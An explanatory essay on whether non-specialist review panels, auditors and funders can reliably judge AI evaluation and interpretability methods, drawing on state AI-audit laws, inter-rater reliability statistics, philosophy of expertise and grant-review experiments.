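# Can non-specialist review panels reliably judge AI evaluation and interpretability methods?

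## What would make a panel's judgement reliable?

An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or tends to do. The most familiar kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. An interpretability method is a procedure for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Somebody has to judge whether a method of either kind is sound before anyone can rely on its results. A small panel usually makes that judgement, and often some or all of its members have never used the method.

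*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill on AI standards, describes an AI feature that Twitter introduced in 2020 to crop users' pictures around faces and other points of interest. Users soon noticed that it favoured white faces over Black faces and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed the pattern. To test for this bias, an evaluator could collect many pictures that each contain two faces, run them through the tool and count which faces it keeps. Almost anyone can follow that method, but fewer people would think to ask whether the paired faces had the same size and brightness, or how lopsided the count must be before chance is no longer a good explanation.

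In interpretability, for example, a researcher might ask why a network labels a photograph "dog". One common method calculates how much the network's score for "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the most influential pixels red. If the red patch covers the animal, the researcher may conclude that the network recognised the dog and not the lawn. Anyone can look at this heat map, but checking the conclusion takes training, because the reader has to know whether the calculation would have coloured the dog anyway.

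### Who the judges are

Much of the research on AI evaluation and interpretability methods appears at machine-learning conferences, whose organisers send each submission to a few researchers who volunteer as reviewers and often work in another part of the field. Funders judge proposals before there are any results. Some funders pick outside reviewers for their knowledge of the topic, while members of a standing panel more often score applications outside their own field, according to *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of grant review.

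Auditors are the newest reviewers. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law on the safety of the largest AI models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

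The Act requires "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of such models. A firm can therefore qualify through the specialists it has hired, and that wording doesn't require the lead auditor, who signs the report, to be one of them.

How much technical judgement the audit requires is debatable. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can check much of this from documents without asking whether the tests measure what they should. But the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, apart from reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who takes that clause seriously has to judge whether the test results support the developer's reassurances. The developer may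 also insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take few or no notes, which makes it harder to get a second opinion.

California has started by regulating the auditors. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. The bill's official digest lists standards of independence, objectivity and integrity, with exemptions for licensed accountants who meet certain conditions, but doesn't mention an examination in AI. The governor signed the bill together with a companion, SB 813, which, according to CIO Dive, establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

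Under California's SB 813, as the bill stood on 1 July 2026, a commission of seven would write the standards for AI audits. One seat would go to an academic with experience of AI safety research, and the others to two businesses, civil society, workers, the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate technical standards and auditing methods across every sector that uses AI. The Chamber speaks for companies that such standards would affect, but its point about numbers bears directly on review panels and is hard to dismiss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested more staff, or working groups that would draft individual standards for the commission.

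### Degrees of distance

A *specialist* is a reviewer who has worked with the technique under review or a similar one. All other reviewers are *non-specialists*, a group that includes a wide range of people.

For the heat map, someone who has published research using such maps is a specialist, as is someone who uses a related method of tracing a network's output back to its input. An AI researcher who trains language models but has never tried to explain one is a non-specialist, although they can read the code and know how the underlying calculation works. A psychologist or statistician is further from the field, and will know what a comparison group is for but may have no idea what happens between the layers of a network. A layperson, who has no research training, is furthest from the field, and many officials are laypeople when the subject is AI.

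Job titles are a poor guide to these distances. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a 2026 review of experiments on peer review, Boudreau argues that expertise on frontier problems is narrow, and that small differences in training change what a reviewer notices, even when they are too small to show up in the name of a field. The label "AI researcher" is too coarse to show such differences. A reviewer can also be close to one part of a study and far from another. The statistician may be the first to see that the cropping test used too few photographs, but the last to see that the heat map is uninformative.

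A reviewer who cannot follow a paper's method can still go by a *proxy*, a sign of quality that they can see without following the technical argument, such as the sample size, the authors' reputation or whether the code is available. *Substantive judgement* requires following the method and checking whether its results support its claims. Specialists also rely partly on indirect signals. Boudreau describes reviewers in general as estimating a work's plausibility and rigour from signals such as the choice of methods and the fit with existing knowledge, rather than rerunning or reanalysing it. Reviewers who know the technique have better signals to go on and can tell when one is out of place.

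### Three tasks

Panels do different jobs under the name of review, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

A panel's most basic job is to reject unsound work, such as a cropping test in which the white faces happened to be larger. To do this, the panel must correctly judge whether each work meets a minimum standard, but it need not compare the works that pass. An audit that ends in a finding of substantial compliance works this way, as does the first round of rejections at a conference.

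To rank sound work, reviewers have to weigh one merit against another, and reasonable people weigh them differently. A funder with twenty competent proposals and money for five can't choose among them by looking for errors.

A panel may also have to predict which findings will hold up when other people repeat them or apply them to a different model. Even a careful study can fail this test through bad luck or because the next generation of AI systems behaves differently, and a careless study can turn out to be right. Funders always face this task because they decide before the results exist.

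Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments from journals, conferences and funding agencies, and concluded that peer review is more reliable for filtering out unacceptable submissions than for finely ranking the better ones. This is the best general evidence that reliability differs between the two tasks. However, Boudreau acknowledges that the experiments did not observe the submissions' true quality, so they cannot show that reviewers filter out the right ones. He also excluded studies that appeared only in conference proceedings or as working papers, as much machine learning research does, so the field's own experiments on reviewing may be under-represented. His conclusion is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption for AI.

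### Reliability, validity and bias

*Reliability* is the degree to which different reviewers, or repeated panels, give the same work the same score or rank. *Validity* is the degree to which scores track what they are meant to measure, such as whether a result is correct or holds up later. Hesselberg and colleagues illustrate reliability with a thermometer. Two readings taken moments apart may harmlessly differ by 0.3 °C, but a difference of 3 °C makes the thermometer useless, whatever the reason. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid, because it consistently shows healthy people as having a fever.

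The constant two degrees are a *bias*, an error in one direction. Noise is random scatter, with no overall direction across the panel. Hesselberg and colleagues divide noise into three kinds, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Some reviewers are stricter than others with everything they read. Some are strict only with certain kinds of work, such as quantitative proposals. The same person may also score the same work differently on another day. With enough reviewers, these deviations tend to cancel if they are independent of one another, but a bias that all the reviewers share remains.

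The effect of a bias that all reviewers share depends on the panel's task. If every reviewer scores every paper one point too high, the ranking stays the same, but a panel that rejects papers below a fixed score will accept too many. If every reviewer gives the extra point only to papers from famous laboratories, the ranking will be wrong too.

### Counting reviewers

The usual measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the papers rather than from the reviewers or chance. At an ICC of 1, all reviewers give a paper the same score. At 0, knowing which paper a score belongs to doesn't help predict the score. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability.

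A single review falls far below that in most studies of grants. What a panel relies on, though, is the average of several reviews, and a formula named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown gives the reliability of that average. If ρ is the ICC for one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers, the reliability of their mean score is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the total variance of single scores is 1, a part ρ comes from the works and the remaining 1 − ρ comes from the reviewers and chance. Averaging over k independent reviewers leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. The works' share of the averaged score's variance is therefore ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula.

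Hesselberg and colleagues estimated ρ = 0.23 for single reviews at the Research Council of Norway. With three reviewers, the reliability of the panel's average score is 0.69 / 1.46, or about 0.47, so less than half of the variation in average scores reflects differences between the applications. With ten reviewers it is 0.749, just below the threshold, and with eleven it is 2.53 / 3.30, or about 0.77. The same formula applies to AI papers, but ρ for a panel on interpretability research could be higher or lower than 0.23.

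The ICC also depends on how much the works under review differ. Suppose removing the worst submissions halves the variance between works, while the reviewers stay just as noisy. The single-reviewer ICC then falls from 0.23 to 0.13, and the panel needs 21 reviewers instead of 11 for its ICC to pass 0.75. Statisticians call this range restriction. It is one reason the same people can look competent when filtering out weak submissions but erratic when ranking the rest, even if they read just as well.

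### When everyone makes the same mistake

The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't account for mistakes that all the reviewers share, which matters a great deal for non-specialists. For example, the main figure of a paper on the heat-map method might show a row of photographs with the red patch sitting neatly on each dog. If the method picks out the outlines of objects in any photograph, whichever network it is supposed to explain, the figure is no evidence about this network. Reviewers who didn't know this would all be impressed by the figure, so they would agree with one another and be wrong. Adding eight more people who know equally little about heat maps would not correct the mistake, because they would be impressed too.

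The ICC is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the works, including how attractive their figures are. If all the reviewers make the mistake of rewarding an attractive figure, their scores move together and the ICC goes up, as it would if they had all recognised better work.

A hypothetical example shows how large the damage can be. It keeps the single-reviewer ICC at 0.23 but assumes that half of it comes from the soundness of the work and half from the appeal of the figures, and that sound papers have no better figures than unsound ones. The two right-hand columns give the correlation between the panel's average score and actual soundness, where 1 would be perfect.

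| Reviewers | Reliability of the average score | Correlation with soundness, no shared error | Correlation with soundness, half of the ICC from figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

If reviewers share no error, adding more of them brings the panel's average as close to the truth as desired. If they do share one, the average converges on a mix of soundness and appeal, so its correlation with the truth never exceeds 0.71, however large the panel. The reliability column is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the scores which one applies.

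Replacing five of the eleven reviewers with people who are not swayed by the figure, but are otherwise equally noisy, raises the correlation between the panel's judgement and soundness from 0.62 to about 0.72. It also lowers the average agreement between pairs of reviewers, so an organiser who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that the panel had become worse.

Only data on real panels can establish how often they share an error in this way, but there are reasons to expect it. Boudreau notes that shared training and conventions lead reviewers in mature areas to correlated judgements, and that this common ground is weaker near the frontier of knowledge. That suggests specialists in a young field such as interpretability will disagree more openly. Non-specialists' judgements may still be correlated, because people who cannot follow the argument have only the same few proxies to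 look at. Discussion can add to the problem. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that panel members may agree in a meeting because they defer to a senior member or anchor on the first opinion voiced, in which case their scores converge without becoming more informative.

### Why agreement is the thing people measure

Agreement between reviewers is easy to study, because a conference or funder already has the scores and anyone with access to them can compute an ICC in an afternoon. Testing the reliability of a whole panel's decision takes more work. The direct test is to send the same applications to two independent panels and compare the outcomes. Hesselberg and colleagues remark that this is usually too expensive and too awkward to organise, but it doesn't require knowing which applications are good.

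Checking whether a panel's judgements are valid requires knowing the right answer, at least approximately, from a source other than the panel. In most sciences this means repeating the study or waiting for later work to confirm or overturn it, which can take years. The evidence also comes mostly from accepted proposals, because rejected ones are usually never carried out and nobody finds out what they would have produced.

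AI research is easier to check in one respect. When researchers release their code and the model remains available, another team can rerun an evaluation, sometimes within a day. This checks whether the reported number was right, but not whether the test measures the ability it is named for. For a heat map, there is seldom an independent record of what the network was actually doing to compare it with.

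To measure validity, researchers often use a later outcome that is easy to count, such as citations. This is a doubtful check for a paper with a misleading figure, because the figure may have misled both the people who accepted the paper and the people who cite it.

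## Must a judge understand a technique to judge work on it?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form, in which a layperson has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

Goldman's novice has no opinion on the subject that he trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert. So he can't start from his own view of it, as a physicist can when assessing another physicist. Review panels judge papers and proposals more often than people, but a member who can't follow a method is in the novice's position when the authors claim it works and another reviewer claims it doesn't.

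### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to judge between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts (including the experts' credentials), their interests, and their track records.

Experts' arguments usually rest on premises that only insiders can check. Even a novice who understands every sentence may be unable to tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

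Counting the experts on each side looks safer, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it isn't. Suppose an expert, X, believes some claim. The novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(X believes it | it is true) / P(X believes it | it is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies again, this time by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

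Suppose X would believe the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The first ratio is then 2, and a novice who began at even odds should now give the claim a probability of 2/3. If Y is as reliable as X and reaches her view independently, the second ratio is also 2, and the probability rises to 4/5. But if Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1, and her agreement adds no evidence. Adding a hundred people like Y wouldn't help either, just as adding reviewers can't cancel an error they all share.

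In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, a novice who wants to rely on those numbers needs some idea of how each expert reached their opinion. Credentials have the same weakness, since Goldman regards a degree or licence as a record that other experts agreed with its holder.

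Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence doesn't help a novice when everyone in a field has the same interest. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all overstate their evidence to outsiders, and the novice then has nobody to compare them with.

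Goldman puts most hope in track records. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy. But novices can rarely see the record. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

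An AI evaluator who predicts that a model will fail at some task can build a track record, because other people will later see whether it fails. Explanations of a network are seldom tested this way, so Goldman's conclusion, which he calls "decidedly mixed", is probably too hopeful for interpretability.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

Goldman assumes that the novice remains a novice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a position between novice and expert, which they call *interactional expertise*. People who have it can't do a field's work, such as building its instruments and writing its papers, but they can discuss that work as insiders do because they have spent years talking with the people who do it. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work itself *contributory expertise*.

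Collins's main example is himself. He began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops. He could not do a calculation or help to build a detector. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of what he had learned. A gravitational-wave physicist asked him and another physicist in the field seven technical questions. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and the other two mistook him for the physicist.

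Collins concludes that someone in his position can make reasonable technical judgements, and he says that peer reviewers are in a similar position. That is a big step from a test in which he answered questions but didn't judge anyone's work. Also, very few reviewers have spent ten years among the people whose papers they read.

A second test, in 2015, used eight new questions and comes closer to what a panel does, because Collins also varied who marked the answers. The respondents were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. The markers saw all the answers in random order and scored each from one to four, so the maximum total was 32.

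| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists | Astronomers and astrophysicists | Social scientists | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| 2 physicists from other specialties | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The specialists gave their colleagues 10 points more than they gave the social scientists. The gap was 7 points among markers who knew Collins's work, 4 among physicists from other specialties, and zero among the remaining social scientists. General training in physics helped markers surprisingly little, and one of the two outside physicists marked almost at random. It didn't help much with answering either. The specialists gave the astronomers an average of 2.4 points per answer, not far above "unconvincing",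 and the most successful astronomer told Collins that he had relied partly on papers he had read as a member of peer review and policy committees.

Collins's own marks are the best evidence on whether someone who can pass as an expert can also rank work. His marks separated the specialists from everyone else at least as sharply as the specialists' marks did. But he placed his own answers five points above theirs, while they had placed his two points below. This was partly ordinary partiality, since people give the answers they believe, and partly ignorance. One question asked which kinds of noise a detector avoids by going underground. Collins had in mind the gravitational pull of moving air on the detector's mirrors, and thought the physicists all had it wrong. After many enquiries he found that he was ten years out of date, and that they now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground.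 So he could tell good answers from poor ones, but could not reliably rank the good ones.

Each group had only two or four markers, so these numbers illustrate a possibility but can't establish the size of the effect. The questions also had accepted answers, which new interpretability papers often lack. Collins's mistake probably matters more for AI than for physics, though, because AI methods change faster, and a reviewer who learned a technique a few years ago may be just as confident and out of date.

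Specialists also know things about one another that never appear in a paper. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published an article claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Weber's credibility had sunk so low that his colleagues ignored the article, although to an outsider it looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize. Going by reputation is not substantive judgement, but an outsider could not have done even that, because only people who talked to gravitational-wave physicists knew Weber's reputation among them.

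### Fields without a test for outsiders

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) asks what gives an outsider reason to trust a whole field. He can't follow aeronautical engineering, but he can see that planes rarely crash, so he has reason to respect the field's licences and peer review. He can't test particle physics this way, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

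Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has no test that outsiders can understand and no link to another field that has one. He considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples. He also says that a field that only partly fits this definition can behave like an island for a while, as high finance did before the mortgage crash, when tests existed but outsiders found them obscure and hard to apply.

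Nguyen thinks that people with partial expertise can identify better experts on such an island, although complete novices cannot. A student, for example, can recognise that her adviser is better than she is because, on reflection, she keeps finding his arguments more convincing than her own. But people choose advisers with the same judgement that they want the advisers to correct, so someone with poor judgement will tend to pick bad advisers and become more confident in their own mistakes. People who start from different views will also pick different experts, so the field can't agree on a credential that would settle their disputes.

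AI evaluation is tied to results that outsiders can see. If a model does well on a programming benchmark and then writes programs that crash, its users will lose faith in the benchmark without having to study it. Interpretability is less closely tied to anything outsiders can see. The tie would be strong if explanations of networks regularly led engineers to repair faults that users had noticed. Until then, an organiser who already believes in heat maps can fill a panel with researchers who use them and, with some justification, call it a panel of specialists.

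The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can work out which scientists to trust on a question such as climate change. They need to check whether the people making a claim have the relevant expertise, are honest and respond to criticism, and then whether the trustworthy ones agree.

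Anderson ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom to the leaders of the field at the top. A scientist from another field is on the third level, or the fourth if they know something directly useful, as a statistician does when the question is about statistics. Anderson says that trust should rise especially steeply over the top three levels, the lowest of which is people who regularly publish in the field. Her ranking therefore helps non-specialists choose judges, but gives them little reason to judge the work themselves.

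Anderson's test for responsiveness comes closer to what reviewers do. Suppose someone denies that fossils of transitional species exist, a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from land animals to whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A layperson can see that this is no answer. But if the denier falsely replies that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, the reply has the form of an answer, and Anderson accepts that her test can't fault it. Authors who respond to a reviewer with a relevant-sounding mistake would also pass.

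Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts agree. This works for climate change. She cites a survey of published papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. But a panel usually sees work too new for consensus, and it can't suspend judgement because it has to fund the proposal or turn it down.

Nguyen would also ask who decides a scientist's rank. Anderson ranks scientists by citations, grants, prizes and elected posts, which mostly come from other scientists in the same field. Outsiders have some reason to accept how climate science ranks its members, because they can compare its predictions about temperature and ice with later measurements. They have less reason to accept such a ranking in interpretability, where a frequently cited author may have persuaded many colleagues of something that nobody has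 been able to test.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Philosophers who work on Goldman's problem mostly ask whom novices should trust, rather than whether novices can judge the work itself. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), they consider it extremely unpromising for novices to settle the issue themselves, because experts have so much more training. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether novices can judge the work themselves.

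Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that people will be able to hand much of the research on alignment over to AI systems. That is only sensible if they can tell whether the research is good, and he thinks they can because verification is easier than generation. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples that support this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but almost anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

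John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, believes that such cases are the exception. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that if he picked a household item at random, such as a keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Companies have no reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong for the same reason, with flaws where the people who ordered it don't know to look.

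Wentworth says his account of Christiano's view is a best guess, and he gives almost no chance that the view is basically right. His evidence is mostly his own experience with products. One reader replied that when they learn more about a popular product, they mostly find good ideas they had missed. Wentworth also says that he and Christiano have argued about whether a common type of portable air conditioner is any good. If two capable people can disagree about that, checking can't always be easy.

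The discussion below the post includes examples closer to peer review. A reader of a biology paper can look for clumsily faked data or for signs that the authors tried many analyses and reported the best one. But the reader can't tell whether the main result is correct, because the paper doesn't contain enough information. A customer who receives a large piece of code has a similar problem, since describing exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

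Christiano's side has two good replies. The first is that a judge doesn't have to decide hard cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and gets one that might be barely over, can ask for a taller one. Similarly, an auditor can often demand clearer evidence from the developer. A conference reviewer has less room to do this because the deadline is fixed, and a funder who rejected everything that was hard to follow would also reject sound but difficult work.

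The second reply is that judges can have help. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that finding every bug in a large program is very hard, but that checking a possible bug is much easier once another AI model has pointed it out. Experiments in which non-experts judge a debate between better-informed parties build on the same idea. This kind of help works best for showing that something is wrong, because a judge who has confirmed some bugs still doesn't know whether there are others.

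### One network, three claims

How right each of them is depends on what the outsider has to check. Suppose a company makes three claims about the network that labels photographs "dog".

First, the company offers a mathematical proof that changing pixel brightness by less than 1% can't change the label of any photograph on a certain list. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from machine-made garbage. But if the company has written its proof in a formal language, he doesn't need to, because a small program can check every step. An outsider still has to read exactly what was proved. The proof doesn't cover dogs in fog, for example. Someone also has to check that the network in the proof is the one the company uses. Within those limits, checking the proof takes very little effort, as Christiano would expect.

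Second, the company reports that the network labels 94% of 1,000 test photographs correctly. Anyone who has the network and the photographs can rerun the test, and anyone who knows a little statistics can work out that, with a random sample of this size, chance typically moves the score by no more than about 1.5 percentage points either way. It is harder to tell whether the network recognises dogs. If nearly all the dogs were photographed on grass and the other animals weren't, a network that recognised lawns could do just as well. An outsider may not think of this, but once somebody has mentioned it, it is easy to check by testing the network on photographs of dogs indoors, which fits Leike's point about bugs.

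Third, the company claims that the network recognises dogs by their ears, and shows a heat map with red ears. An outsider could cover the ears with grey patches and see whether the network becomes less certain. But it might become less certain because its training photographs had no grey patches. Covering an equal area elsewhere would help to rule that out, but wouldn't show whether the network uses the ears themselves or the outline of the whole head. Each check raises another possible explanation, and there is no known correct answer to compare the results with. A reviewer who doesn't know which alternatives are plausible can't tell when they have checked enough, and so is in the same position as Wentworth's buyer.

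### What the two sides would expect to find

Studies of reviewers can test much of what is in dispute. If checking is usually easy, reviewers who have never used a technique should find errors in work on it nearly as often as those who have. If Wentworth is right, they should find errors clearly less often, with the widest gap for errors that people think of only after using the technique themselves.

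It also matters whether reviewers recognize when they don't understand the work. One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that a reviewer who is unsure can ask for an explanation or reject the work, so the main danger is a reviewer who is confident but has missed something. The reader thought this was rare among good reviewers. A study could test this by comparing reviewers' confidence with their accuracy.

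Help from others is useful only if non-specialists can tell a real flaw from an invented one. If they accept most objections that sound technical, a panel that listens to critics will reject a lot of valid work.

The case for judging work by outward signs holds only if those signs still track quality when authors know that reviewers look for them. Wentworth's example of household goods suggests that producers will improve what buyers notice and neglect the rest. Anderson's argument therefore requires at least some signs that are hard to fake, such as a willingness to share data and methods.

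If non-specialists can predict which findings other teams can reproduce, they know something about the quality of the work, even if they can't explain the method. Specialists who predict no better would have a weaker claim to be the only competent judges.

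## What difference does knowing the subject make to a review?

In Norwegian data, Hesselberg and colleagues found that two specialists who read the same application agreed less closely than two people from outside the field. Before the analysis, they had predicted that specialists would agree more closely, as we would expect if specialists can see quality that other reviewers miss.

### Experts disagree slightly more

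Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. Some reviewers were hand-picked outside experts and the rest were panel members, and all of them scored applications from 1 to 7. The researchers measured disagreement by how far each score was from the average that reviewers of the same type gave the same application. For example, if three experts give 4, 5 and 6, their scores are on average two-thirds of a point from their mean. Across all the data, the average distance was 0.57 points.

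After adjustment for research area, grant size and other factors, outside experts disagreed by 0.088 points more (about 15% of that average) than panel members whom the funder had asked to read an application in depth. They disagreed by only 0.056 points more (about 10%) than ordinary panel members, who disagreed a little more than the in-depth readers did.

None of this shows that experts are worse judges. The funders matched reviewers to applications instead of assigning them at random, and may have sent outside experts the most complex applications, which would probably divide any group of reviewers. Experts may also notice questions of method that informed people disagree about.

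The measure of disagreement also makes small groups appear to agree more than large ones, because each reviewer's own score is part of the average. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread, four reviewers' scores will on average lie 22% further from their group's mean than two reviewers' scores will. That difference is larger than the gap between experts and panel members, and Hesselberg and colleagues' model has no term for group size.

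Larger disagreement in points also doesn't always mean lower reliability. At the Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, reviewers disagreed least, by 0.54 points, but had the lowest single-reviewer ICC, at 0.18. This is range restriction again, because most of its applications received similar scores. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated ICCs only for panel members and in-depth readers, so the outside experts' reliability is unknown. If the experts' scores also varied 15% more from one application to the next, their ICC would be no lower than the other reviewers'.

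The Austrian Science Fund is a useful comparison because it sends every application to at least two international experts for review. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 of these reviews from 1999 to 2009 in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*.

| Funder | ICC of one reviewer | Reviewers per application | ICC of their average score |
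|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 2.8 | 0.50 |

A single Austrian expert was about as reliable as a single Norwegian panel member. The comparison is rough, because applications may vary more in one country than in the other, but it suggests that a funder can't expect hand-picking experts to bring reliability close to the usual threshold of 0.75.

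In Austria, humanities reviewers had the highest ICC of any field, 0.32, and bioscience reviewers the lowest, 0.18. In Norway, reviewers disagreed most about the humanities and least about mathematics and the natural sciences. Mutz and colleagues' estimates for Austria show how both can be true. On Austria's scale of 0 to 100, the variance of scores for the same application was about 157 in the humanities and 134 in the natural sciences, so humanities reviewers disagreed slightly more. But the variance between applications was 81 in the humanities and only 36 in the natural sciences, which made good and bad humanities applications easier to tell apart.

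Neither study treats AI as a separate field, and an AI funder can't use an ICC from a field whose applications vary more or less than those it receives. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has sent some papers to two separate committees, which provides more direct evidence on AI.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer responded to it. Subject knowledge is a factor of the second kind, because the same person can be an expert on one application and an outsider on the next. To study its effect, researchers have to measure how well each reviewer knows the subject of each application.

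### Closer reviewers give lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this question in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals, each about six pages long, for research on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's most published researchers to evaluate them. Roughly a third had published on these diseases, another third had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither.

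Each evaluator received 15 randomly assigned proposals, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. A difficult proposal was therefore as likely to reach an outsider as an insider, which avoids the main problem with the Norwegian data. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

To measure *intellectual distance*, Boudreau and colleagues used the keywords that librarians assign to medical papers from a fixed list of 26,579 terms. A librarian assigned the same kind of keywords to the proposals. Each proposal then becomes a list of numbers, **p**, with a 1 for every keyword that applies and a 0 for every other. Each evaluator becomes a list **e**, which counts how many of their papers carry each keyword. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

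cos θ = (**p** · **e**) / (|**p**| |**e**|)

Suppose a proposal has the keywords "insulin", "mice" and "obesity". An evaluator with ten papers on insulin and ten on asthma would have a similarity of 0.41 to the proposal. If the second ten papers were about obesity instead, the similarity would be 0.82, and with no keywords in common it would be zero. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked all the pairs of evaluator and proposal from the closest to the most distant.

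The evaluators closest to a proposal's subject scored it 0.86 points lower than those furthest from it, after adjustment for how strict each evaluator was and how well each proposal did overall. The standard error was 0.33, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 points. The middle of that range is a substantial effect, given an average score of 5.7.

Boudreau and colleagues looked for two patterns that would suggest evaluators were marking down close proposals as rivals for money and attention: a sudden drop in scores for the proposals closest to an evaluator's own work, or a drop for close proposals that were also unusually novel. They found neither, and scores rose steadily with distance. Distant evaluators' scores were also no more scattered than those of close evaluators, which is evidence against the idea that distant evaluators know less and so guess more.

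Boudreau and colleagues conclude that experts notice more about a proposal, and that most of what only they notice is bad, because anyone can usually see an idea's promise but it takes knowledge to see why it might not work. This explanation fits the data, but it depends on ruling out other explanations, since the experiment recorded evaluators' scores and not the faults they found.

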